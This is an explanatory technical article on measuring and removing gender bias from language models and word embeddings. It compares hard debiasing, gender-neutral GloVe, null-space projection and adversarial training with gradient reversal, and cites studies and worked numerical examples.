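# Removing gender bias from text generation models: adversarial training and null-space projection compared

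## Gender bias in generated text and the vectors behind it

Gender bias in text generation is a systematic difference between what a language model writes about men and what it writes about women. For example, a biased model might continue "He was known for" with "being strong and assertive" and "She was known for" with "being quiet and shy", an illustration from *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Actual outputs can be cruder. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019), GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continued "The man worked as" by describing a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart and "The woman worked as" by describing a prostitute.

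Newer models still write differently depending on gender, though the difference may be visible only across many texts. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models for bedtime stories, using requests that were identical except that the child was a daughter or a son. Across some 62,700 stories, words of agency (initiative, assertiveness) appeared 8.5% more often for sons, and words of communion (warmth, care) 6.7% less often. Human judges who read 50 pairs of stories largely agreed with the word counts for communion but hardly with those for agency, so the agency figure reflects vocabulary more than what the characters do. Newer models are also not always fairer. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), messages from GPT-5 varied more with the gender in the prompt than those from GPT-4.1.

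Language models compute with vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, sentences or the text so far, and these vectors contain information about gender. Adversarial training tries to remove this information by training the model against a classifier that tries to detect gender. Null-space projection tries to remove it by projecting out the directions that separate male from female examples. Both methods act on the vectors, but readers see only the text, so it matters a good deal how the vectors produce the text.

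### From the prompt to the next word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it turns the text so far, the context c, into a vector f(c). Researchers call such a vector a representation. Every token w in the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, e(w). The model multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, which gives the inner product e(w)·f(c), the token's score. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

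p(w | c) = exp(e(w)·f(c)) / Σᵥ exp(e(v)·f(c))

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary. The model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and starts again.

The formula also shows where a pronoun can act. Write c₁ for "He worked as a" and c₂ for "She worked as a". When one compares "doctor" with "nurse" in the same context, the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of their odds is (e(doctor) − e(nurse))·f(c). Changing "she" to "he" therefore shifts the log-odds by

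(e(doctor) − e(nurse)) · (f(c₁) − f(c₂)).

If this product is 0.7, the odds of "doctor" against "nurse" roughly double. If it is zero, the odds don't change, no matter how far apart the two context vectors are.

### Bias in one word and in a whole text

Liang and colleagues separate two places where bias can appear. A model has a local bias if the swap changes the distribution over the next token:

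p(w | c₁) ≠ p(w | c₂).

The standard example of gender bias in generated text is a model that gives "doctor" a higher probability after "He worked as a" than after "She worked as a". The two next-word distributions are never exactly equal in practice, so the difference between them is measured with standard distances between probability distributions.

A debiased model should still predict the right word, as well as treat men and women equally. In "The man performing surgery on a patient is a", the word "surgery" is a good reason to predict "doctor". A method that made "doctor" equally unlikely for men and women would pass the test for local bias but leave a worse model. Liang and colleagues therefore also check that the correct word keeps a high probability in both versions of the sentence.

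Global bias concerns the complete continuation. The model finishes both prompts, producing texts s₁ and s₂, and a classifier g scores each text. The model has a global bias if g(s₁) ≠ g(s₂). For example, continuing one prompt with "being strong and assertive" and the other with "being quiet and shy" shows global bias, because the contrast lies in the whole phrase rather than a single noun.

g usually measures sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the language is overall. Sheng and colleagues proposed measuring regard instead, which is how well or badly the text makes the reader think of the person described. A sentence saying that someone is a pimp and has a happy friend has positive sentiment but negative regard, while a sentence about a person known for kindness who died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard. Human ratings of sentiment and regard had a correlation of 0.95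 for sentences about a person's reputation and 0.70 for sentences about jobs, since job descriptions use neutral words for occupations that people rank very differently. GPT-2 produced more negative regard for women when the prompt was about work, but more negative regard for men when it was about reputation.

Because the model samples its tokens, a single pair of continuations is weak evidence of bias. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) generate many continuations of each prompt and compare the two distributions of sentiment scores using the Wasserstein-1 distance. For every threshold between 0 and 1, they take the absolute difference between the shares of texts that score above it, then average these differences. With 1,000 GPT-2 continuations each for a friend who is a baker and a friend who is an accountant,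 the distance was 0.13, and the baker's continuations were more positive. The same procedure works for "he" and "she".

### Reading gender from a vector

All of this concerns what the model writes. A separate set of terms describes what someone can learn from its vectors.

A protected attribute, written z, is a property that should not influence the output. For the two prompts above, z is the gender of the person described. Elsewhere it is the gender of a text's author, or of the child who will hear the story, and results for one may not carry over to another. Most studies allow z only two values, male and female. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, acknowledge that gender is not binary but defend the simplification because many real decisions still use the two categories. That defence is fair for a hiring tool but weaker for generated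 text, where the test leaves out people outside the two categories. Some studies apply the same tools to other attributes. Elazar and Goldberg also look at race, which they infer from dialect, and at age, while Liang and colleagues look at religion.

Researchers test whether a vector reveals z by training a classifier to predict z from it. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. If the fifth coordinate is high after "he" and low after "she", a large weight on that coordinate is enough to predict z. A nonlinear classifier, such as a small neural network, can also use how coordinates interact. It could learn that z is male whenever two coordinates have the same sign, which a linear classifier cannot do.

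Leakage is how much more accurately a classifier can predict gender from a model's vectors than by guessing from the base rates. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict whether a Twitter message mentioned another user, a task with no built-in link to gender. They then trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the writer's gender from the network's vectors. It was 60.1% accurate on data where guessing gives 50%, a leakage of 10.1 percentage points.

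An attribute is guarded if no classifier of a given kind can predict it better than a constant guess, and linearly guarded if those classifiers are linear. Nonlinear classifiers may still be able to predict a linearly guarded attribute. In *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), linear classifiers could tell male-associated from female-associated words with only 49.3% accuracy after projection, while a small neural network still reached 85.0% on the same vectors. Guardedness also depends on the data set. Gender may be guarded across a collection of biographies but still predictable among the nurses in it, because patterns in other professions can cancel out the pattern among nurses.

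The TPR gap returns to behaviour, though to the behaviour of a classifier and not of a text generator. TPR stands for true positive rate, the share of a class's members that the classifier correctly recognises. With Y for the true class, Ŷ for the predicted one, and z and z′ for the two values of the attribute Z, the gap for class y is

GAP(z, y) = P(Ŷ = y | Z = z, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | Z = z′, Y = y).

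If a program that guesses professions from biographies recognises 90 of 100 male surgeons and 75 of 100 female ones, the gap for surgeons is 0.15. De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced this measure in *Bias in Bios* (2019) and found that the gap closely follows the share of women in an occupation, with women faring worst relative to men where they are few. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) subtracts the male rate from the female one, which would make the surgeons' gap −0.15. The measure requires a correct answer to compare with, which an open-ended story lacks, so generated text calls for the local and global measures.

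### Two strategies for removal

Adversarial training changes the model itself. While the model learns its main task, a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict z from the representation, and gradient reversal pushes the model towards vectors on which the adversary fails. Since the adversary can be a neural network, the method can in principle remove nonlinear traces of gender. It requires a training run and a main task, which makes it awkward to apply to word vectors that someone else has already trained. Success against the adversary also doesn't guarantee success against other classifiers. Elazar and Goldberg found cases where the adversary performed at chance level but an attacker, a classifier trained afterwards, could still extract the protected information from the encoder's output, so the terms "adversary" and "attacker" should not be used interchangeably.

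Projection leaves the trained model unchanged and edits the vectors it produces. The method finds directions along which the representations of male and female examples differ, then multiplies each vector by a matrix P that removes them, so that f(c) becomes P f(c). Ravfogel and colleagues get these directions from linear classifiers trained to predict z, and their P maps every vector into the classifiers' null space, the set of vectors to which those classifiers assign the score zero. The operation takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It protects only against linear classifiers, but that seemed to suit language models because the score e(w)·f(c) is itself linear in f(c).

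### Why the two tests can disagree

An attacker can put its weights on any direction, and training finds the one that works best. Next-token probabilities, however, depend on f(c) only through its inner products with fixed word vectors. A difference between "he" and "she" contexts can therefore be easy for the attacker to detect but have almost no effect on any word's score. If the attacker works on an earlier layer of the network, later layers may also discard the information it found.

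Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The name's gender had virtually no effect on the length, complexity or style of GPT-4's replies. A linear classifier could still recover the name's gender with 71.7% accuracy from the vectors of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. Comparing these two results requires caution because they come from different models. Unlike the name's gender, the style of the request did affect the replies. Hedges, tag questions and other features more common in women's writing drew plainer and less formal replies.

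Muthukumarana and colleagues, by contrast, took both the vectors and the stories from one network, again Llama-3.2-3B. A classifier distinguished daughter requests from son requests with 99.75% to 100% accuracy using the network's vectors, and the stories for sons had 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per thousand. The researchers then replaced the vector at the last token of the prompt with the corresponding vector from the opposite request, at three different depths. If that vector carried the difference into the story, the swap should have moved the word counts towards the other gender. None of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable effect beyond that of a random change of the same size. Gender could still have influenced the stories, because the word "daughter" or "son" remained earlier in the prompt and the later layers could still draw on it. But the result shows that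 being able to read gender almost perfectly from the vector at a given point is not evidence that the text depends on the information at that point.

Generated text can also differ by gender when a linear test finds no gender in the vectors. Imagine vectors with two coordinates that form four equal clusters, one in each quadrant, male where the coordinates share a sign and female where they do not. An ordinary logistic classifier trained to predict gender does no better here than a constant guess. But if a softmax chooses among four words, each the most likely in one quadrant, the chosen word reveals the quadrant and therefore the gender. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) prove that such classifiers exist whenever the data divide this way. On real biographies, after linear removal of gender, they found softmax classifiers with four to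 eight classes that recovered it perfectly. They had built those classifiers to do so, and classifiers trained in the ordinary way to choose between two professions leaked far less. Still, a language model's last step is a softmax over its entire vocabulary, so a linear final layer does not guarantee that gender stays removed.

Researchers have studied whether bias in the vectors (intrinsic bias) rises and falls with bias in behaviour (extrinsic bias). Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two across many trained models in 2021 and found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages, according to *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026). *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) points the same way for social class. It asked eight current models to guess social standing from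 Chilean surnames, and then to judge otherwise identical applicants. Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for upper-class surnames than for common ones, but its decisions were practically the same for both. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.201, though eight data points are too few to rule out a real link, and the study measured associations from the models' answers, not their vectors.

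*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that the early studies mostly used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector, and tasks far from what language models do now. Some later work found a stronger connection between bias in the vectors and bias in the generated text when models receive their task through a prompt or write summaries.

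## Removing one gender direction from word vectors

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) presented an early and influential projection method for static word vectors. The researchers used 300-dimensional vectors that word2vec had learned from Google News articles. Differences between these vectors reflect relations between words, so man − woman is close to king − queen, but it is also close to computer programmer − homemaker. The researchers generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" from the vectors. For 29 of them, at least five of ten crowd workers rated the analogy a gender stereotype, such as "nurse" for "she" and "surgeon" for "he".

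Hard debiasing finds one gender direction, removes it from the vectors of words that should be neutral, and then makes those words equally distant from both words in each gendered pair.

### How hard debiasing works

The direction comes from ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. A single pair would be unreliable, because "man", for instance, is also a verb and an exclamation. Write dᵢ for the difference between the two vectors of pair i. The gender direction g is the vector of length 1 that makes

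Σᵢ (dᵢ·g)²

as large as possible, which is the first principal component of the differences. In the Google News vectors it accounts for about 60% of their variance. One direction can be a poorer summary elsewhere. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, trained their own vectors on newspaper text and Wikipedia, and there the share was only some 40%.

The method also needs to know which words to change, since "queen" should keep its gender and "nurse" should not have one. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gender-specific words with the help of dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases. All the others count as neutral. Each neutral word w loses its component along g, and dividing by the length of what remains brings the vector back to length 1:

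e(w) ← (e(w) − (e(w)·g) g) / ‖e(w) − (e(w)·g) g‖

After this step "babysit" could still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words also differ in ways that g does not capture. The last step therefore equalises a list of 52 gendered pairs. For a pair (a, b), it averages the two vectors and deletes the average's component along g. Call the result ν. The new vectors are

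e(a) ← ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g
e(b) ← ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

where a is the word that originally had the larger component along g. The two words keep opposite genders but now differ in nothing else.

Every neutral word is therefore equally close to both words of an equalised pair. For a neutral word n, e(n)·g is zero, so e(n)·e(a) and e(n)·e(b) both equal e(n)·ν. Because all the vectors have length 1, the two distances are also equal.

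The guarantee covers only neutral words and the pairs on the list. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves a stronger version for algorithms such as word2vec, which in effect compress a table of how often words occur together. Under idealised conditions, projection gives the same vectors as training on a corpus in which the two words of each defining pair are interchangeable. This holds only if one removes every difference dᵢ, not just their main direction, and does not rescale the vectors beforehand. Even then, the result does not extend to other pairs. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be closer to "policeman" than to "policewoman", or the reverse, because the difference between those two words need not be the same as the difference between "man" and "woman".

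The guarantee also would not carry over to next-word probabilities if someone applied the method to a language model's word vectors. The "he" and "she" contexts differ by f(c₁) − f(c₂), and neutralising "doctor" and "nurse" would cancel the effect of only the part of this difference that lies along g. The rest of the difference could still shift the odds between the two words.

The method reduced the share of stereotypical analogies from 19% to 6%, and the vectors now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed. Hall Maudslay and colleagues later found a loss of accuracy that those scores did not reflect. The error rate on analogies that should hold, such as boy : girl :: nephew : niece, rose from 9.3% to 27.1% for the newspaper vectors and from 8.7% to 18.8% for the Wikipedia vectors.

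### Confining gender to one coordinate during training

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, built the separation into training. They modified GloVe, an algorithm that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur together, by reserving one coordinate for gender. The training loss is

J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

where J_G is GloVe's ordinary loss and the two λs are weights, both 0.8 in the experiments. J_D rewards the model for moving male words such as "waiter" and female words such as "waitress" apart on the reserved coordinate. J_E deals with the other coordinates. It takes the average difference between male and female words there as a gender direction, then penalises each neutral word by the square of its component along that direction. Anyone who wants vectors without gender can afterwards drop the reserved coordinate.

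For occupation words, the average component along the he–she direction was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe and 0.052 in the gender-neutral version. Hard debiasing of the ordinary vectors reduced it to 0.019.

### Gender in the remaining coordinates

Both methods count success by the component along a gender direction. This component contributes very little to how similar two words are. If u and v are neutral words, and u⊥ and v⊥ are their vectors without the component along g, then before debiasing

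e(u)·e(v) = (e(u)·g)(e(v)·g) + u⊥·v⊥.

Neutralising removes the product of two words' gender components from their similarity and, apart from the rescaling, leaves the rest unchanged. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average gender component of 0.08 across 327 occupations. For two occupations with that component, similarity falls by 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, on a scale where identical words score 1. Neighbouring words will therefore nearly always remain neighbours.

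A toy example shows why this matters. Give each word two coordinates, gender (negative for female) and topic:

- nurse (−0.4, 0.8)
- receptionist (−0.3, 0.7)
- captain (0.5, −0.6)
- programmer (0.3, −0.7)

Deleting the first coordinate, which is the gender coordinate, leaves 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and −0.7. A classifier that labels positive numbers "female" and negative numbers "male" still gets all four words right. The inner product of "nurse" and "receptionist" only drops from 0.68 to 0.56. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 separates the two groups further, moving the words to 1, 1, −1 and −1.

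Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that real debiased vectors behave much like this. They excluded inherently gendered words such as "mother" and labelled the rest male or female by their component along he − she before debiasing. They then ran several tests on the vectors from both methods.

In the first test, they used k-means, a clustering algorithm that uses no labels, to sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters. In the second, they trained an attacker, a nonlinear support vector machine, on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tests. They also proposed a new measure, bias by neighbours, which is the percentage of a word's nearest neighbours that were originally male-biased. For example, "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher",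 even if it is no longer closer to "she" than to "he". The last two rows of the table give the correlation between this measure and a word's original bias.

| Test | Google News vectors | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Attacker's accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
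| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Gender-neutral GloVe does better than the other method on the clustering test but worse against the attacker. K-means looks for the largest division among the words, which may not be gender, while an attacker with labelled examples can also find a smaller one. A poor match between clusters and gender is therefore weak evidence that gender information has been removed. In *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), the match for one set of Dutch vectors was only 61.1% before debiasing and 60.5% after. For two other sets, it was nearly perfect both times.

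Gonen and Goldberg also ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether one group of words is closer than another to a given set of words. Men's and women's first names still differed in how close they were to words for career and family, mathematics and art, and science and art. The p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 for hard debiasing, and 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064 for gender-neutral GloVe. This is the weakest part of their evidence, because a p-value doesn't measure the strength of an association and, as Ethayarajh and colleagues show, WEAT can depend heavily on the choice of words. For example, "door" comes out more male than "curtain" when "masculine" and "feminine" stand for the genders, but more female when "man" and "woman" do. Gonen and Goldberg took their lists from earlier work, though, so they did not choose words to get this result.

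Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tried deleting more than one direction, using the principal components of gendered pairs in three sets of vectors. Deleting the first component brought the average component of neutral words along the gender direction almost to zero. Deleting more reduced WEAT scores only slowly and unevenly, while words increasingly lost their original neighbours. A handful of word pairs may be a poor source for finding the remaining gender information. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites an argument that this information is spread over hundreds of directions, and Ravfogel and colleagues removed many directions that classifiers had learned from the data. Gonen and Goldberg expected adversarial debiasing of word vectors to fail in the same way as the two methods they tested, because it relied on the same definition of bias, but they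 did not test it.

### Stereotype or topic?

In these tests, a word's "gender" is its stereotype score before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg computed the labels from the original vectors, so near-perfect accuracy on those vectors is expected. After debiasing, the attacker can still predict the score from the rest of the vector. Gonen and Goldberg tested only the 5,000 words with the most extreme scores, out of about 26,000 in the Google News vocabulary. The words in between may be much harder to classify.

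The words at those extremes differ a lot in subject matter. The male-biased words include "rookie", "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery", and the female-biased ones "bra", "breastfeeding", "watercolors" and "sew". *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* (2020) found a similar division in Google News vectors, with leadership, sports and strength on the male side and physical appearance on the female side. An algorithm that separates sport from clothing will score well on the clustering test even if it has detected nothing about gender itself. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues raise this objection in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2022), pointing out that the recovered groups might reflect types of occupation that happen to match gender stereotypes.

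Some of these similarities are also worth keeping. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for good reasons, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues, with Gonen among them, say much the same of "engineer" and "car". A method that aimed only to break up the clusters could remove these useful similarities too. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) describes deleting the first principal component of the most biased words' own vectors. In the toy example, that component lies mostly along the topic coordinate, so deleting it would remove the clusters and most of what distinguishes a nurse from a captain.

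But topic can't be the whole explanation. If it were, swapping the genders in the training text would leave the clusters unchanged, because the sentences would still be about football or sewing. Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped gendered words, as well as men's and women's first names, in a randomly chosen half of the documents and then trained new vectors. The purity of the clusters, a measure of how well they match the original bias, fell by 58% for the newspaper text and 39% for Wikipedia. Projection, even with the same names as extra pairs to equalise, reduced it by only 11% and 1%. A good part of the grouping therefore came from words appearing near mentions of men or women in the text. A nonlinear classifier could still label 88.9% of the biased words correctly in the swapped Wikipedia vectors, and topic is a plausible reason for much of that.

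For some uses, it matters little whether the male cluster reflects gender or a topic such as sport. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program that screens résumés. If the program learns from past decisions to prefer words from the male cluster, it will favour men over women without ever using a gendered word.

### Effects on programs that use the vectors

Clusters and attackers don't show how a program will behave, and *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) advises engineers to test the application itself. Zhao and colleagues did so for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" is the CEO, which fits the stereotype. If "she" replaces "he", the correct answer is still the CEO but goes against the stereotype. With ordinary GloVe vectors, a coreference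 system scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that went against it. Hard debiasing cut the difference to 15.7 points and gender-neutral GloVe to 20.5, or 16.1 without the reserved coordinate. Removing one direction therefore roughly halved this bias, even though an attacker could still find a lot of gender information in the vectors.

The same method made an occupation classifier less fair. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained networks to predict occupations from the biographies in the *Bias in Bios* data. The average TPR gap was 0.091 with ordinary GloVe vectors and 0.119 with hard-debiased ones. An attacker that predicted gender from the network's representation of a biography was also more accurate with the hard-debiased vectors (88%, up from 86%).

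Prost and colleagues trace this to the words that hard debiasing leaves gendered. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, erratic components along g normally obscure the clear signal from "he" and "she". Neutralising those words removes the noise but not the signal. This probably also explains why coreference improved, since that task compares a pronoun with an occupation word, and hard debiasing neutralises the occupation word. The biography classifier can still get gender directly from the pronouns.

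Prost and colleagues then neutralised the entire vocabulary, including "he" and "she". After equalising, the two words in each gendered pair had identical vectors. The TPR gap fell to 0.069 and the attacker's accuracy to 66%, while accuracy on occupations barely changed, from 81.8% with the original vectors to 81.7%. Merging the pairs on its own lowered the gap to 0.080, half of the full improvement. Projecting every word without merging any pairs raised it to 0.103.

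## Training a text encoder against a bias classifier

Hard debiasing removes a direction that its users choose in advance. Adversarial training does not require them to specify which part of the vector contains gender information, because the adversary learns to find it while the network trains.

In the network that Elazar and Goldberg trained, an encoder turns a text x, such as a tweet, into a vector h(x). From this vector a task classifier predicts a label y, such as positive or negative, and the adversary predicts the protected attribute z. Let L_y and L_z be the losses of the two classifiers. Both are cross-entropy losses, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. Training has two objectives:

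- the adversary minimises L_z
- the encoder and the task classifier minimise L_y − λL_z

The minus sign lowers the encoder's loss when the adversary makes errors. The weight λ sets how much those errors count compared with errors on the task.

### One step of gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a simple way to pursue both objectives in a single training run. They wanted image classifiers trained on one kind of picture, such as computer-generated digits, to work on another, such as photographs of house numbers, so their adversary predicted which kind a picture was. They placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes the vector on unchanged when the network computes its predictions, but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ during backpropagation.

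A gradient measures how fast a loss rises as a number in the network increases, and training moves that number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. As an example of one training step, suppose the encoder represents a man's tweet as a vector with one coordinate, h = 0.5. The adversary multiplies h by a weight w = 2 and converts the result into a probability that the author is male, 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

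1. The gradient of L_z with respect to w is −(1 − 0.73) × 0.5 = −0.13, so w rises and the adversary improves.
2. The gradient of L_z with respect to h is −(1 − 0.73) × 2 = −0.54. Without the reversal layer, this would raise h as well, making gender easier to read. The layer turns it into +0.54λ.
3. Say that a higher h would help with the task, and that the gradient of L_y with respect to h is −0.2. The encoder receives the sum, −0.2 + 0.54λ.

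With λ = 1, the sum is 0.34, so h falls towards zero, where the adversary does no better than chance. With λ = 0.2, the sum is −0.09, and h rises because the benefit to the task outweighs the penalty. Ordinary backpropagation then uses the sum to compute the gradients for the encoder's weights.

An adversary that has barely begun to learn gives useless gradients, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ from 0 to 1 during training. They used λ = 2/(1 + e⁻¹⁰ᵖ) − 1, where p is the share of training completed. With this schedule, λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the run.

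### What an ideal adversary would guarantee

In theory, the method can remove all information about gender, including information encoded nonlinearly. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) proved this for an adversary that takes a network's output as its input. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proved it for an adversary that takes the encoder's vector.

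Hold the encoder fixed for a moment. Let p(z | h) be the true shares of men and women among the texts with vector h, and q(z | h) the probabilities that the adversary outputs. Its expected loss splits into two parts:

L_z = H(Z | h) + E[KL(p(z | h) ‖ q(z | h))]

H(Z | h) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about gender that remains once the vector is known. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. An adversary that can represent any function and trains to completion will therefore output the true probabilities, and its loss will equal H(Z | h).

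The encoder's objective then becomes minimising L_y − λH(Z | h). On average, knowing the vector cannot increase uncertainty about gender, so H(Z | h) is at most H(Z), with equality only if the vector and gender are independent. With as many men as women, H(Z) is log 2, or 0.693. If each vector came from one gender 70% of the time and the other 30%, the adversary's loss would be 0.611, and the encoder could still raise it by mixing the groups further. When H(Z | h) reaches its maximum, no attacker can predict gender from the vector better than a constant guess would.

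Whether the encoder removes all gender information also depends on the task loss, L_y. When gender is irrelevant to the task, the encoder can reach the best value of both L_y and the adversarial term at once, which Xie and colleagues call a "win-win equilibrium". When gender helps to predict y, the two terms conflict, and λ determines how much gender information remains.

If h is independent of gender, any prediction computed from h alone must satisfy demographic parity, meaning that each predicted label is equally common among men and women. In their appendix, Elazar and Goldberg also claim that, on balanced data, a guarded vector ensures equality of odds, which requires that men and women with the same true label receive each prediction equally often. That step of the proof fails. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of men's tweets and 70% of women's, with errors equally common in both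 directions, and the vector contains only its prediction. The classifier labels half of each group's tweets positive, so the vector is independent of gender, but the TPR gap is 0.2.

### Limited adversaries and unfinished training

A real adversary network has a fixed size, so part of the divergence term may never reach zero. The encoder can then increase L_z without removing any gender information, by storing it in a form the adversary cannot use. For example, a linear adversary would do no better than chance on the four-cluster vectors described earlier. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) repeated adversarial training on synthetic data with 100 random seeds. The results were unstable, and the attackers' accuracy was rarely as low as 50%.

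The adversary must also keep up with an encoder that changes at every step. A small example shows how this can go wrong even when the adversary is powerful enough. Let the encoder output u for men and −u for women, and let the adversary multiply this by v. Its loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵘᵛ), which is approximately log 2 − uv/2 near zero. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of η, gradient reversal gives

u ← u − ηv/2
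v ← v + ηu/2

Gender disappears from the output only when u = 0. But each step multiplies u² + v² by 1 + η²/4, so the pair (u, v) circles zero and slowly moves outwards. Updating u and v in turn stops the circle from growing, but the pair still doesn't reach zero. The adversary performs at chance when v passes through zero, but u is then furthest from zero, so if training stopped there, a new attacker could easily read gender from the output.

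Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, observed this kind of circling in a linear model whose encoder, adversary and task classifier had one weight each, with the task weight fixed at zero. Larger networks behave less simply, but there is little theoretical assurance that they converge either. Louppe and colleagues note that nobody had proved convergence for an adversary that takes a finite number of steps between the encoder's updates. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, show that ordinary gradient descent can violate the conditions under which an optimiser converges, and recommend more elaborate numerical solvers.

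Roy and Boddeti also changed the encoder's goal. The standard objective favours vectors on which the adversary gives the correct gender a probability of, say, 10%, but anyone could then recover gender by reversing its answers. They instead trained the encoder to push the adversary's probabilities towards equality. On synthetic data with a binary attribute, a new attacker reached 63% accuracy, compared with 70% under the standard objective, so the vectors still revealed some information about the attribute.

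### An adversary that receives the prediction

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) connected the adversary to the network's prediction Ŷ instead of its internal vector. The vector may then contain any amount of gender information, provided the prediction doesn't reveal it. For a classifier, Ŷ is the set of predicted probabilities, since gradients cannot pass through a yes-or-no decision.

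The adversary's other inputs select the fairness criterion:

| The adversary receives | Its loss without the prediction | Criterion if the prediction adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ŷ | H(Z) | Demographic parity |
| Ŷ and the true label Y | H(Z given Y) | Equality of odds |
| Ŷ, for examples of class y only | H(Z given Y = y) | Equality of opportunity: no TPR gap for class y |

The reasoning is the same as for the encoder's vector. Suppose the task is to predict professions, and most nurses in the data are women. An adversary that receives only Ŷ can infer "female" from the prediction "nurse", so the network has to predict "nurse" at the same rate for both genders. If the adversary also receives Y, it already has the true profession, and Ŷ helps it only by adding information about gender, for instance if the network misses male nurses more often than female ones.

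Zhang and colleagues also changed the update. Let g_P be the gradient of the task loss and g_A the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. The predictor moves against

g_P − proj(g_P) − αg_A

where proj(g_P) is the component of g_P along g_A, and α plays the part of λ. If g_P = (2, 1), g_A = (1, 0) and α = 1, plain gradient reversal gives (1, 1). A step against this vector lowers the adversary's loss, which is the opposite of what the method intends. Subtracting the projection, (2, 0), gives (−1, 1), and the adversary's loss now rises.

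They tested equality of odds on US census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without the adversary, the model correctly identified 63.3% of the high-earning men and 55.1% of the high-earning women. With it, the rates were 56.5% and 55.4%, so the TPR gap shrank from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1, almost entirely because the model missed more of the high-earning men. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. They describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy". Their first attempts often ended nearer to demographic parity than to equality of odds, until they let α grow during training and reduced the step size.

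### Adversarial debiasing of word vectors

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to analogies. To complete "he is to she as doctor is to", their model computes v = e(she) + e(doctor) − e(he), then outputs v − (w·v)w, where w is a learned vector. The adversary is trained to predict the correct answer's component along the gender direction g. The model would perform the same projection as hard debiasing if w equaled g, but the learned w had a length of 0.96 and an inner product with g of 0.55, which puts it about 55 degrees from g. "Obstetrician" and "pediatrician" replaced "nanny" and "maid" among the top completions, but "nurse" stayed first. The researchers attribute this to "nurse" being the nearest neighbour of "doctor" in the word vectors they used.

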